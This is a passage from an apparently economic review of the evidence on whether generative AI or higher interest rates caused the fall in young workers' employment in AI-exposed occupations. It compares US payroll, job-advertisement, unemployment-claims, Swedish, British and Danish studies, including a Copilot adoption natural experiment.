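Allowing for education halves the gap, from 18 points to 9, but it isn't clear that this adjustment is right. If something else has damaged the job market for graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, then 9 points is the better estimate. But AI is especially good at work that relies on textbook knowledge, so it may threaten graduates' jobs in particular. Allowing for education would then remove part of AI's effect, and 18 points would be closer to the truth. This is hard to settle with the data, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth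 has more than 35 per cent graduates. The gap also appears among occupations where fewer than 30 per cent of workers have degrees, so education is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The pandemic rise in young workers' employment in exposed occupations also accounts for part of the later fall. Relative to the least exposed occupations, this employment rose by about 13 points between 2018–19 and the middle of 2020, and it has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise, which leaves about 17 points to explain.

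National surveys show a smaller gap. In the American Community Survey, a yearly Census Bureau survey, the gap between 2022 and 2024 was 2.2 points and could have been zero, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP records. The gaps are similar in professional, information and financial services, at 21 points in the survey and 23 at ADP's clients. They differ most in education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing much faster in exposed occupations than in unexposed ones. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights survey responses explain part of the difference.

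Young people may therefore be moving into office jobs at hospitals, schools and public agencies, which would make their job losses smaller than the payroll figures suggest. But the survey is little reassurance to someone set on a job in software or finance.

The monthly household survey provides contrary evidence. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* cites work by Eckhardt and Goldschlag, who used the survey and found that unemployment had risen less in exposed occupations than in others. The survey has a much smaller sample than ADP, so it provides little evidence about narrow groups such as 23-year-old programmers.

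### Google's case for interest rates

*Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026) studied 238 million American job advertisements posted between September 2019 and August 2025. Curto Millet is Google's chief economist and Iscenko works on his team. Google sells AI, so it has an interest in the findings.

They found that job advertisements for the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began raising rates, and fell sharply for the rest of the year. ChatGPT was not released until November. If employers had already cut hiring, employment would have started to fall around November anyway, as people left and nobody replaced them.

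AI is also an unlikely cause of the first stage of the decline, because employment fell so quickly. Among software engineers and customer service workers aged 22 to 25, almost half of the fall had happened by June 2023. OpenAI did not release the business version of ChatGPT, with its assurances about privacy and security, until August 2023. At the end of that year, fewer than one in ten large American firms planned to use AI to produce goods or services within the next six months.

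Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that exposed jobs suffered most because many are in information, finance, and professional and technical services, which they describe as the industries most sensitive to the cost of capital. These industries employ about 38 per cent of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with less than 2 per cent in the least exposed fifth. This comparison leaves out construction, which higher interest rates also hurt and which employs many of the least exposed workers. It shows that many exposed jobs are in rate-sensitive industries, but not that exposed jobs are more sensitive to rates than the least exposed jobs.

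They add that job advertisements also fell more for exposed jobs than for others in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been the cause. But the ADP records show that hiring fell less in exposed jobs than in others during the pandemic. Advertisements are evidently an imperfect guide to hiring, which weakens the argument from 2020 and, to a lesser extent, the argument from 2022.

Finally, they report that advertisements for junior and senior jobs in the most exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel after the spring of 2022, and that the junior ones levelled off sooner. If AI were replacing beginners, we would expect junior advertisements to fall further than senior ones.

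### How a hiring freeze shrinks the youngest group

Iscenko and Curto Millet use a simple example to explain how employment could fall only among young workers even if employers stopped hiring juniors and seniors alike. In the example, an occupation has 100 workers of each age from 22 to 65. Every year 100 people join at 22, everyone else grows a year older, and the 65-year-olds retire, so there are always 400 workers aged 22 to 25.

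Now suppose that employers hire nobody for a year and lay nobody off. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and leave the group, and no new 22-year-olds replace them:

400 − 100 = 300, a fall of 25 per cent

Every older group stays the same size, because younger colleagues move up to replace those who leave. The occupation as a whole shrinks by only about 2 per cent. If employers had halved their hiring instead, 50 people would have joined, and the number of workers aged 22 to 25 would have fallen by 12.5 per cent, to 350.

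This example undermines one of the Stanford arguments. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think that a general shock to exposed occupations should also have reduced employment among experienced workers, which did not fall. But in the example, a shock unrelated to AI shrinks the youngest group by a quarter and leaves the other groups unchanged.

But the example concerns one occupation, whereas the Stanford result is a gap between occupations. If hiring halved in every occupation, the young group would shrink by 12.5 per cent in exposed and unexposed jobs alike, and there would be no gap. If hiring halved in exposed jobs but fell by only a fifth in the others, the young groups would shrink by 12.5 and 5 per cent, so young employment in exposed jobs would fall about 8 per cent relative to the others. The freeze can therefore explain the gap only if hiring fell more in exposed jobs. The ADP records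 show that it did, but not whether AI or interest rates caused the difference.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge one exception, in which an equal hiring freeze would produce a gap for a few years. Many less exposed jobs don't need a degree, so people start them at 18. During a one-year freeze, 21-year-olds already in these jobs turn 22 and replace the workers who age out of the 22-to-25 group. A graduate occupation has no 21-year-olds to replace them, so it loses a quarter of the group. To test whether this explains the gap, they looked at jobs that don't require a degree and at workers aged 18 to 21, where people in exposed and unexposed jobs start at more similar ages. They found a similar gap in both cases, so different starting ages probably aren't the main cause.

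#### Why the gap could keep growing after rates peaked

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also argue that interest rates probably didn't cause the gap, because it kept widening long after rates stopped rising in 2023. The table uses the same imaginary occupation to show why this argument is weaker than it sounds. It gives the change in the number of workers aged 22 to 25 if hiring falls once and then stays at its new level.

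| Lasting fall in hiring | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | −5 per cent | −10 per cent | −20 per cent | −20 per cent |
| 50 per cent | −12.5 per cent | −25 per cent | −50 per cent | −50 per cent |

Employment keeps falling for four years because each smaller intake replaces a larger one hired before the shock. A single drop in hiring in spring 2022 could therefore have kept reducing young workers' employment until spring 2026, even with no further change in interest rates.

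Real firms also recruit people aged 23, 24 and 25, so more of the decline would come in the first two years. The actual decline has not slowed in that way. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘It’s not going away’* that young workers' employment in highly exposed jobs fell by 2.8 per cent up to April 2024 and by about 4 per cent a year after that. A single fall in hiring does not explain this acceleration well. Something must have reduced hiring further in 2024 or later, when interest rates were steady or falling.

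### How both sides cite the same study of interest rates

The dispute now depends on whether jobs exposed to AI are more sensitive to interest rates than other jobs. Iscenko and Curto Millet think they are. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, in their February 2026 reply, found that they are slightly less sensitive. Both sides rely on the same research by three economists at the Vienna University of Economics and Business.

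*The heterogeneous impact of monetary policy on the US labor market* (Zens, Böck and Zörner, 2020) estimates how unemployment in 32 groups of American occupations responded to unexpected rises in the Federal Reserve's interest rate between 1978 and early 2019. These rises increased unemployment most among transport workers, such as lorry drivers and freight handlers, and hardly affected it among medical staff.

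They then looked for features of the work that predicted a large response. Unemployment rose more in occupations that involved a lot of manual work, that employers could easily move abroad, or that were concentrated in industries that rise and fall with the economy. It also rose more in occupations with a lot of routine work, but this result was weak and met even the loosest usual standard of statistical significance in only four of eight versions. Abstract work, such as solving complex problems, made little difference.

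Iscenko and Curto Millet cite Zens and colleagues' result for routine work, summarizing it as evidence that rate rises do more harm to workers whose tasks are easily automated. That description seems to fit AI-exposed jobs, but Zens and colleagues meant tasks that a conventional computer or robot could do, and they took their measure from an old government dictionary of occupations. The measure is a poor stand-in for AI exposure because it counts much of a programmer's work as abstract rather than routine, even though AI can now do a lot of it.

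Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead compared each occupation's total response to a rate rise with its AI exposure. Builders, for example, are very sensitive to interest rates and barely exposed to AI, which helps explain the result. They also split occupations into more and less rate-sensitive halves, and found that young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI did worse than average in both.

The Stanford reading is the relevant one because, when borrowing becomes more expensive, employers respond to a job as a whole, not to its routine tasks with everything else held constant. Likewise, when researchers leave a shock out of their analysis, the bias in their estimate depends on the total difference in sensitivity to that shock between jobs exposed to AI and other jobs.

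The data are badly suited to the purpose, however. They put all technical professionals in one group, combine workers aged 15 to 64, and stop before the pandemic. They also measure unemployment by occupation, which leaves out graduates who have never had a job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that the measure of rate sensitivity mostly reflects how interest rates affect industries that produce goods, and may miss how the 2022 rate rise affected office work. The second row of the earlier table is therefore less reassuring than it looks. Adjusting for rate sensitivity changed the gap by only a tenth of a point, but adjusting with a poor measure would remove little of the effect of interest rates even if that effect were large.

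Iscenko and Curto Millet could have made a better case with the result for jobs that are easy to move abroad. Zens and colleagues count a job as easy to move if it needs little face-to-face contact and can be done off site, which describes a lot of the office work exposed to AI. This feature also predicted sensitivity to interest rates much better than routine work did. But it is only one of several features that matter, and the others make many jobs that aren't exposed to AI sensitive too.

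### When the decline began inside firms

The two sides are closer on timing. For their February reply, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used firm-time fixed effects, statistical controls that remove the effects of events common to a whole firm in a given month. If a bank cuts its young staff by 10 per cent in jobs not exposed to AI and by 14 per cent in exposed ones, the controls remove 10 points as the result of the bank's own troubles and leave 4 points to explain.

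With these controls, the decline among young workers in the most exposed jobs became statistically significant only in 2024. Brynjolfsson and colleagues concluded that the earlier decline was at least partly due to factors other than AI, conceding much of what Iscenko and Curto Millet argued about 2022 and 2023. The 2024 timing also fits the slow spread of AI through large firms better than it fits an effect that began within weeks of ChatGPT's release.

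Firm-time controls can't remove every effect of interest rates. If higher interest rates lead the bank to cancel a new app but keep all its branches open, it will need fewer developers and just as many cleaners. The controls would leave that difference in the estimate, where it could be mistaken for an effect of AI.

The results have also become less stable. After Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved how they match job titles to occupations and filled in missing ones, the estimates with firm-time controls still pointed to a decline in the most exposed jobs, but their precision depended on which firms were included. The comparison without those controls hardly changed. The 2024 starting date and the 16 per cent figure both came from the estimates with controls, so both are less certain than they seemed in February.

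### Unemployment claims and recent graduates

If interest rates hurt young workers, there should be signs that they hurt other workers too. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) looked for such signs in monthly claims for unemployment benefit from January 2015 to October 2025. The lead author, Morgan Frank, has posts at Case Western Reserve University, at Microsoft's AI Economy Institute and at the Stanford lab where Brynjolfsson works. Another author works for Revelio Labs, which supplied some of the data.

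Workers in exposed occupations are normally much less likely to claim benefits than workers in unexposed ones. Frank and colleagues found that this advantage began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. The risk of unemployment in exposed occupations stopped rising in the quarters after the release, when AI should have begun to push it up.

They also tested the two explanations against each other. A statistical model that included only ChatGPT's release showed a large increase in risk for exposed occupations afterwards. When they added the combined effect of AI exposure and the Federal Reserve's interest rate, this combined effect accounted for most of the change. The effect of ChatGPT's release was no longer significant, and including it improved the model's fit by less than a thousandth.

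This is good evidence that a simple before-and-after comparison can make the effects of interest rates look like those of AI, but weaker evidence that interest rates were the cause. During the study period, the Federal Reserve's rate first rose above 3 per cent only about ten weeks before ChatGPT's release, and it stayed above that level afterwards. Anything else that began to hurt office workers in 2022 and continued, such as the end of the pandemic hiring surge or the new tax rule, would produce much the same result in the model. Frank and colleagues say they cannot tell these causes apart.

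The claims data also use just 22 broad occupation groups, which put programmers with statisticians and receptionists with payroll clerks. More importantly, people who have never had a job usually can't claim unemployment benefit, so the figures leave out most of the new graduates at the centre of the dispute. The study's claims results and the Stanford payroll results can both be right if employers kept their experienced staff and stopped recruiting beginners.

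Frank and colleagues studied graduates using 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates of 2021 and 2022 took a smaller share of the jobs most exposed to AI than earlier graduates had at the same stage, and the shortfall began before ChatGPT was released. They were also under-represented in well-paid jobs generally, which suggests that something broader than AI was affecting graduates.

For the class of 2021, the shortfall appeared in the first few months after graduation, before the Federal Reserve raised interest rates, so rate rises can't have started it either. The same profiles contain a result more favourable to the AI explanation. After ChatGPT's release, the extra starting pay that graduates earned in occupations more exposed to AI shrank by about 70 per cent, although the salaries are estimates from Revelio's model.

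### Vacancies and payrolls in Sweden

Sweden is a useful check because its central bank raised rates in April 2022, also about seven months before ChatGPT, and because its government keeps payroll records for every worker. Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues studied 4.6 million advertisements on the public employment service's website. After the rate rise, vacancies fell at every level of exposure to AI, and they fell by about 12 per cent more in highly exposed occupations than in others. The researchers found no statistically significant further fall after ChatGPT's release.

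They attribute the general decline in vacancies to interest rates, which the timing supports. The extra 12 per cent decline in vacancies for exposed jobs is harder to explain. They found no link between an occupation's AI exposure and its sensitivity to interest rates, so the rate rise should not have reduced vacancies more in exposed jobs than in others. Either the measure of sensitivity misses something about office work, or another shock hit these jobs at about the same time.

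The payroll records show a different pattern for young people. Lodefalk and colleagues compared exposed and less exposed occupations within the same employer, before and after ChatGPT. By the first half of 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 5.5 per cent relative to the others. Most of this fall came from reduced hiring, as in the United States. Workers aged 31 to 49 were essentially unaffected.

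The Swedish decline is much smaller than 19 per cent, but it comes from records that cover the whole workforce, so it cannot be a peculiarity of one payroll company's clients. It also remains after controlling for anything that affected a whole employer. A closely related study found no comparable effect in Finland, and adjusting for differences in industries and occupations did not explain the contrast. If AI reduces the hiring of beginners, it does so faster in some countries than in others.

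### Junior and senior software advertisements

In *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026) directly challenge Iscenko and Curto Millet's finding that junior and senior advertisements fell together. The three Northeastern University researchers used advertisements from the same data company, Lightcast, but looked only at particular occupations. They counted an advertisement as junior if it asked for three years' experience or less, and as senior if it asked for four or more.

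In the year after ChatGPT's release, job advertisements for junior software developers fell by 14 to 15 per cent relative to those for senior developers. The fall was smaller in related technical jobs, and there was none in mechanical engineering, where AI could do much less of the work. Large firms accounted for most of the fall.

The two teams' definitions of a junior job may explain much of the disagreement. Iscenko and Curto Millet used Lightcast's own classification, which infers seniority from job titles and descriptions. Westby and colleagues used the experience that employers asked for, and found that employers had begun asking for more under the same job titles. Suppose there are 100 junior and 100 senior advertisements, and employers raise the requirement from three years to four in 8 of the junior ones. The count becomes 92 junior and 108 senior:

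92 ÷ 108 = 0.85

Junior advertisements have fallen by 15 per cent relative to senior ones, even though employers are advertising as many jobs as before. A classification based mainly on job titles could show no change. For a new graduate, though, the effect is the same as if those 8 jobs had disappeared.

Higher requirements don't prove that AI is responsible, because employers also raised them after the Great Recession, when they had many applicants to choose from. Westby and colleagues acknowledge that requirements rise in weak job markets. The comparison with mechanical engineering helps rule out a slump that hit every technical job equally. But software had its own slump in 2023, after a much larger hiring surge, and laid-off developers with several years' experience competed for the remaining jobs. The change also began almost at once, when few firms had adopted AI. Employers may have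 stopped advertising for juniors in anticipation of AI, since advertisements are easy to change. But Frank and colleagues cite an experiment in which employers who learned how much office work AI could do changed their expectations but not their hiring plans.

### Which claims survive

Job advertisements were already falling in both the United States and Sweden before ChatGPT was released, so it did not start the slump in hiring for exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that other causes contributed to the decline in 2022 and 2023. AI almost certainly does not account for the whole 19 per cent.

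Interest rates don't adequately explain the whole gap either. They explain the general fall in vacancies well, but nobody has shown that they affect the hiring of young people more in jobs exposed to AI than in others. They also can't easily explain why the decline sped up after 2024, or why Swedish employers cut young people's jobs more in exposed occupations than in other occupations at the same workplace.

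The evidence still shows that young people have lost ground in occupations exposed to AI, at least among ADP's clients and in Sweden. A national survey also supports this finding for American professional, information and financial services. AI is a credible cause of part of the decline since 2024, but the American estimates vary too much with education and the choice of firms to show how large that part is.

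The Federal Reserve raised its rate again in September 2026, which could make data from 2027 less useful for settling the dispute. If employers had cut hiring only once, in 2022, the youngest group should have stopped shrinking relative to its peers by 2027, and a gap that was still widening would point to a newer cause. But the 2026 increase could start another decline of the same kind.

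## Research designs that separate AI from the business cycle

To separate AI's effect from those of higher interest rates, the end of the pandemic hiring surge and the new tax rule, researchers need a comparison in which the other shocks cancel out. Some economists have compared coders with colleagues in other jobs, or firms that had an early chance to buy an AI tool with firms that had to wait. Others have compared jobs within a sector or a firm, or followed individual workers. The results of these studies seem to conflict, partly because the studies measure different things.

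### Comparing coders with the rest of their industry

When higher interest rates shrink a software firm, it needs fewer coders, but also fewer salespeople and accountants. If AI takes over some of the coding, mainly the coders should lose ground. Crane and Soto used this difference to split the growth in coder employment into two parts:

within-industry part = sum over all industries of s × (c − g)

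between-industry part = sum over all industries of s × g

growth in coders = within-industry part + between-industry part

For each industry, s is its share of all coders at the start of the period, c is the growth in its number of coders, and g is the growth in its whole workforce. Here is an invented economy with two industries.

| | Share of coders (s) | Growth in workforce (g) | Growth in coders (c) | Between-industry part | Within-industry part |
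|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 60 per cent | −5 per cent | −10 per cent | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Banking | 40 per cent | +2 per cent | 0 | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Both | 100 per cent | | −6 per cent | −2.2 | −3.8 |

The number of coders falls by 6 per cent. If both industries had kept coders at a constant share of their staff, it would have fallen by only 2.2 per cent. An effect of AI should appear in the other 3.8 percentage points, which come from the fall in coders' share of staff. Crane and Soto left coders out when they measured each industry's growth, because any jobs that coders lost to AI would otherwise have reduced the industry total and looked like an industry shock.

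Without this adjustment, coder employment grew 3.9 percentage points a year more slowly after ChatGPT's release than before it. The adjustment reduces that slowdown to 3.2 points, so industry shocks account for only about a sixth of it. These shocks matter more in industries where over a tenth of the staff are coders, and the adjustment there reduces the slowdown from 6.2 points a year to 3.6.

From a base of 5.8 million coding jobs, a shortfall of about 3 per cent a year comes to roughly 500,000 jobs over three years. Crane and Soto do not conclude that AI destroyed that many jobs. The total number of coders kept growing, and many people who would have become coders will have found other work. Coders' average pay also shows no break in 2022.

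#### How well the industry adjustment works

A placebo test applies a method to a case where it should find no effect. Crane and Soto ran one on the 20% of jobs in which people use Claude least, and found no significant slowdown relative to those workers' industries. But when they left out 2022 and 2023, they found a slowdown of about 1 point a year, compared with 4.4 points for coders. Something other than AI may have been changing the mix of jobs, but its effect seems too small to explain the slowdown for coders.

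They also tried the method on older technologies. The number of American bank tellers hardly changed for decades after 1980, even though cash machines had taken over much of their work. The method shows that banks would have employed far more tellers if tellers had remained a constant share of staff, so it correctly detects the machines' effect. But cash machines also made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and needed tellers to staff them. The method counts those extra jobs as industry growth rather than as an effect of the machines. If AI makes software cheaper and software firms expand as a result, the 3 per cent shortfall will likewise overstate the net loss of coding jobs.

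The timing is hard to explain by AI alone. On a graph, the gap between actual and expected coder employment widens clearly only in mid-2024. A statistical test for sudden changes in trend picks out June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release and three months after interest rates began to rise. Crane and Soto suspect that the test is combining the end of the pandemic with a later effect of ChatGPT. That is possible, since the test also picks out October 2017, when nothing obvious happened. But it provides no evidence that the trend changed after ChatGPT's release.

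The result also depends on who counts as a coder. The main definition covers about 3.7 per cent of American workers and includes web developers and database administrators as well as programmers.

| Definition of a coder | Slowdown, in points a year | Statistically significant at the 5 per cent level |
|---|---|---|
| Main definition | 3.2 | Yes |
| Group a quarter smaller | 2.8 | Yes |
| Group half the size | 1.2 | No |
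| Group a quarter larger | 1.9 | No |
| Main definition without software developers | 4.2 | Yes |

A weaker result is unsurprising for a larger group, which includes people who write little code. The result for the half-sized group is more troubling, because this group focuses on the jobs with the most programming, where an effect of AI should be strongest. When Crane and Soto also left out 2022 and 2023, growth in this group sped up relative to its industries. Small samples may explain this, but the 3 per cent figure is less reliable than the main result suggests.

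#### When an industry shock changes the mix of jobs

The method assumes that a shock to an industry leaves its mix of occupations unchanged. Suppose a software firm has 40 coders and 60 other staff. When interest rates rise, it cancels a new product and cuts 5 coders, but keeps the other 60 staff to serve existing customers. The method would treat the entire 12.5 per cent fall in the number of coders as specific to coders, even if the firm had never used AI.

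The tax rule could have had a similar effect, because it made developers, but not salespeople, more expensive to employ. Crane and Soto point out that the slowdown was almost as large, at 3.0 points a year, in industries where coders are a small part of the workforce and the rule probably mattered less. They also cite Du and Li, who found no fall in firms' own research spending. Both findings make the tax rule a less likely explanation, but they don't address the effect of interest rates.

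The assumption fails more seriously if downturns speed up automation, as the changes in job requirements after the Great Recession suggest. The within-industry part would then include jobs that firms automated only because business was slow. Crane and Soto's figure would measure the combined effect of AI and the downturn on coders, and that effect could shrink once the economy recovered.

### Comparing jobs within the same sector

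Employers can also respond to AI by changing what a job involves. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, studied this in 9.4 million American job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025. They used one AI model to list the tasks in each advertisement and another to judge whether generative AI could at least halve the time each task took without making the result worse. Each advertisement got an exposure score from 0 to 1, which was higher the more tasks AI could speed up.

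Average exposure fell from 0.404 before ChatGPT's release to 0.389 afterwards. To see why, Wang and colleagues grouped the advertisements by occupation, industry and seniority. Exposure can fall because employers hire for different jobs, for example by advertising for fewer technical writers, or because they redesign jobs, for example by asking accountants to draft fewer reports. From the third quarter of 2023, hiring for different jobs accounted for 52 per cent of the movement in exposure, redesign for 39 per cent, and the two happening together for the remaining 9 per cent.

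Higher interest rates could cause the shift towards less exposed jobs by reducing hiring in finance and software, where exposure is high. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation within each broad sector and combined the results, holding each sector's weight fixed. If higher rates cut every kind of job advertisement in finance by a fifth, the combined result would not change. In this version, the shift was somewhat smaller and the amount of redesign was almost the same.

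That removes shocks that affect a whole sector equally, but the sectors are very broad. Professional services includes law firms as well as computer systems design, so a slump in software would still change the mix of jobs within the sector. The shift away from AI-exposed work among senior jobs began in the second quarter of 2022, before ChatGPT was released and just after the first interest rate rise.

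Job redesign is harder to attribute to interest rates, because expensive borrowing gives an employer no obvious reason to stop asking accountants for written reports. It is the study's best evidence that AI is changing work. But the study has no comparison group unaffected by AI, and the total change in exposure is small. Evidence of redesign also doesn't show how many jobs employers cut.

### Comparing jobs and firms

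The firm-time controls in the Stanford payroll study remove shocks that affect a whole firm equally, but they can also remove part of AI's own effect. Suppose AI helps an insurer win customers, which adds 5 per cent to employment in every job, but also replaces 8 per cent of its claims clerks. The number of clerks falls by 3 per cent overall. With firm-time controls, the estimate would be an 8 per cent fall relative to the firm's other jobs, because the controls remove the 5 per cent growth that all jobs shared. The estimates therefore measure how employment in some jobs changes relative to others at the same firm, not how many jobs AI has eliminated.

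Comparing whole firms keeps that growth in the estimate. *Generative AI and Labor Market Outcomes* (Klein Teeselink, 2025) compares British firms and occupations with high and low exposure to AI between 2021 and 2025. Highly exposed firms reduced employment, mostly in junior posts.

A comparison between firms removes shocks that affect all of them alike, such as a general fall in consumer spending, but not a rise in interest rates that hurts exposed firms more. That is a real possibility if highly exposed firms are often in software and finance, as they are in the United States. The concentration in junior posts matches the American and Swedish findings but doesn't establish the cause, because firms that stop hiring for any reason usually end up with fewer juniors.

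*How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) gives a less dramatic British estimate, putting job advertisements in the second quarter of 2025 at 5.5 per cent below the level they would have reached if hiring patterns from before ChatGPT had continued. AI's share of that gap depends on whether those patterns would have continued without it. The paper also finds that the extra pay for AI-exposed tasks was about 12 per cent lower in 2023/24 than in 2017, but some of that fall may have come before ChatGPT.

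### Using software contracts to isolate AI's effect

The ideal experiment would give an AI tool to some firms at random and make the others wait. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, found something close to this in the way large companies buy software. They studied 5,414 multinational firms that employ 45 million people, including 38 per cent of American programmers. All were already paying GitHub to store and manage their code. In January 2023 GitHub began selling businesses Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests code and answers questions about it. GitHub belongs to Microsoft, where Dillon is a researcher.

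#### Why simple comparisons contradict each other

Raymond and Dillon first made two simple comparisons between firms that adopted Copilot and firms that did not, to show what a study would find without a natural experiment.

| Comparison | Technical hiring | Technical headcount |
|---|---|---|
| Adopters after buying Copilot | down 5 per cent | up 2 per cent |
| Eventual adopters after ChatGPT's release | down 10 per cent | up 7 per cent |

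Firms that later bought Copilot had hired unusually fast in 2021 and then slowed down sharply during 2022, before it was on sale. As a result, AI would appear to destroy jobs if we measured hiring, but to create them if we measured headcount. Suppose a firm hired 30 engineers in 2021 and 20 in 2023, while 10 left each year. Its hiring has fallen by a third and it has more engineers than before, but neither change is evidence of Copilot's effect.

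#### How contract reviews act as an instrument

Programmers at large companies usually can't install new tools until lawyers, security staff and buyers approve them, and bringing these people together for a single purchase is slow. But they already met regularly to review each firm's contract with GitHub, so a review was a convenient time to consider Copilot.

Raymond and Dillon took each firm's next review date from GitHub's records for December 2022, before Copilot went on sale to businesses. A firm with a review in February 2023 had an easy chance to buy Copilot months before a firm with a review in October. For each month, they compared hiring at firms that had reached their review with hiring at firms still waiting for theirs. High interest rates and the tax rule affected both groups, so neither distorts the comparison unless it hurt firms with early reviews more than firms with later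 ones.

The review date works as an instrument if it affects hiring only by changing when firms adopt Copilot. It clearly affected adoption. In the months before a review, about 4 per cent of firms without Copilot bought it each month. That share jumped in the month of the review. A year after their review, firms were about 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs.

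Firms with early and late reviews were similar in their past hiring, mix of staff and industry, but bigger firms usually had earlier reviews because GitHub's sales staff had tended to sign up their largest customers early in the year. Allowing firms of different sizes and industries to follow different trends barely changed the results.

#### What happened to hiring

Twelve months after the review, firms were hiring 7.6 per cent fewer technical workers than they would have been if they were still waiting for it. This average covers all reviewed firms, including those that would have bought Copilot anyway and those that still hadn't bought it, so the effect on firms that adopted because of the review must be larger.

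For this step, Raymond and Dillon used quarterly figures, in which hiring was about 7 per cent lower and adoption 21.5 percentage points higher after a year. Among 1,000 firms that would each have hired 10 people, that would mean 700 fewer hires and 215 more adopters. If only the 215 firms that adopted because of the review were responsible for the drop, they must have cut 700 of their 2,150 expected hires, or about a third. The exact calculation uses logarithms and gives 29 per cent.

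The uncertainty range for that figure runs from a fall of about 61 per cent to a rise of about 9 per cent, so the true effect could be zero. The 7.6 per cent fall in monthly hiring is statistically significant, but the 7 per cent fall in quarterly hiring is not. These results are good evidence that Copilot reduced hiring, but they don't show reliably by how much.

Firms did not noticeably increase layoffs, and workers did not leave faster. Raymond and Dillon can rule out a rise of more than about 12 per cent in total departures. Technical headcount was 1.6 per cent lower after a year, which is not statistically significant but is about what the fall in hiring would produce. The average firm had 823 technical workers and hired 17.7 a month, so a 7.6 per cent cut in hiring means 16 fewer hires over a year, or 2 per cent of the technical staff. Firms also advertised fewer technical jobs, and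 each advertisement stayed up for about as long as before, so hiring probably did not fall just because firms were struggling to find people.

#### Which jobs lost out

The fall in hiring was almost entirely in junior jobs that involve a lot of coding. Hiring did not fall more in coding-heavy roles overall, or among juniors overall. Among firms that adopted because of the review, hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40 per cent, though the range of uncertainty again just includes zero. Hiring did not clearly fall for experienced software engineers or for engineers who maintain systems and infrastructure.

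The difference between roles is much better established than the 40 per cent figure. After a review, the number of juniors hired for each experienced worker fell by 15.5 per cent more in coding-heavy roles than in other technical roles. This comparison removes any shock that changes junior and experienced hiring in a role by the same proportion. An ordinary fall in junior hiring should also have affected cybersecurity and hardware design.

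This changes which jobs are easiest for beginners to enter. Before Copilot, 72 per cent of junior technical hires went into coding-heavy roles, and Raymond and Dillon's estimates imply that adoption reduces this share to 52 per cent. Experienced software engineers were also affected, because new hires had about 1.3 more years since their first degree and more often held a postgraduate one. A programmer with three years' experience could therefore find it harder to move up, even though firms were still hiring experienced people.

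#### Whether something else could explain the fall

Contract reviews might coincide with annual budgets, when firms often reset their hiring plans. To test this, Raymond and Dillon looked at reviews a year earlier, before Copilot was on sale, and found no significant effect on hiring. But they could follow firms for only two quarters after those earlier reviews, so the test could have missed a later fall, and hiring fell mainly in the third and fourth quarters after the Copilot reviews. That delay is also evidence against a budget cut, which should reduce hiring sooner.

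The accountants are a more convincing comparison group. Nearly all the firms employ some, and a general freeze on office hiring or the purchase of other AI tools should have affected them too, yet hiring of accountants did not fall after the reviews. A cut limited to the technology budget could have left accountant hiring unchanged, but it would not explain why firms kept hiring juniors for technical jobs that involve little coding.

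The design doesn't show why managers hired less. Copilot may have saved enough time that firms needed fewer juniors, or managers may have expected time savings that didn't happen. The results also cover one year at large firms, where workers used tools that mostly suggested code or answered questions. More recent tools can finish long tasks on their own and could replace workers with more experience. Small firms might respond to cheaper software by building more of it.

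### How much of the hiring slump AI explains

Technical hiring at these firms fell by 29 per cent between 2022 and 2024, from 55.3 to 39.2 people per firm per quarter. Raymond and Dillon estimated Copilot's share of that fall under three assumptions.

| Assumption | Hires lost per firm per quarter | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a review had the same average effect at every firm | 1.7 | 10 per cent |
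| Copilot reduced hiring only at firms that adopted because of the review | 3 | 19 per cent |
| Every adopter cut hiring as much as those firms did | 8.1 | 51 per cent |

The last row is easy to check. About half the firms had adopted Copilot by 2024. If each of them hired 29 per cent fewer people because of it, Copilot would explain roughly half of the overall fall, which was also 29 per cent. Since this is the largest of their three estimates, Raymond and Dillon conclude that a wider contraction in the market for technical workers accounts for at least half of the slump.

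"At least half" is not a strict limit. Firms that bought Copilot without waiting for a review might have cut hiring more than the others, and all three estimates depend on the 29 per cent effect, which is very uncertain. The rest of the fall includes any effect of ChatGPT and other AI tools, as well as the economic effects of interest rates, the tax rule and the end of the pandemic hiring surge. Raymond and Dillon acknowledge that they can't separate these.

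Two other facts support their conclusion without relying on those assumptions. Technical hiring began to fall in March 2022, ten months before businesses could buy Copilot. At firms that never adopted Copilot, monthly hiring fell by a third, from 2.7 per cent of staff in January 2022 to 1.8 per cent in December 2024. Some employees at those firms may have used other AI tools, but AI seems unlikely to explain most of that decline, especially the part in 2022.

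### Following workers in Denmark

The Danish economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied workers' actual use of AI rather than which occupations might use it. They surveyed workers about chatbots and linked the answers to government records of pay and hours. Their 2025 paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, found little effect on wages or employment, according to Crane and Soto. Wang and colleagues report that the 2026 follow-up again found effects close to zero on earnings and hours, with little statistical uncertainty. Workplaces that adopted chatbots did reorganise tasks and create some new AI-related roles.

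Comparing Danish adopters of AI with non-adopters removes shocks that affect all Danish workers alike, including much of the effect of interest rates. Tracking the same people or workplaces over time also removes lasting differences between them. The main remaining problem is that adoption is a choice. If ambitious workers take up chatbots first and would have earned more anyway, their rising pay could hide a loss caused by AI.

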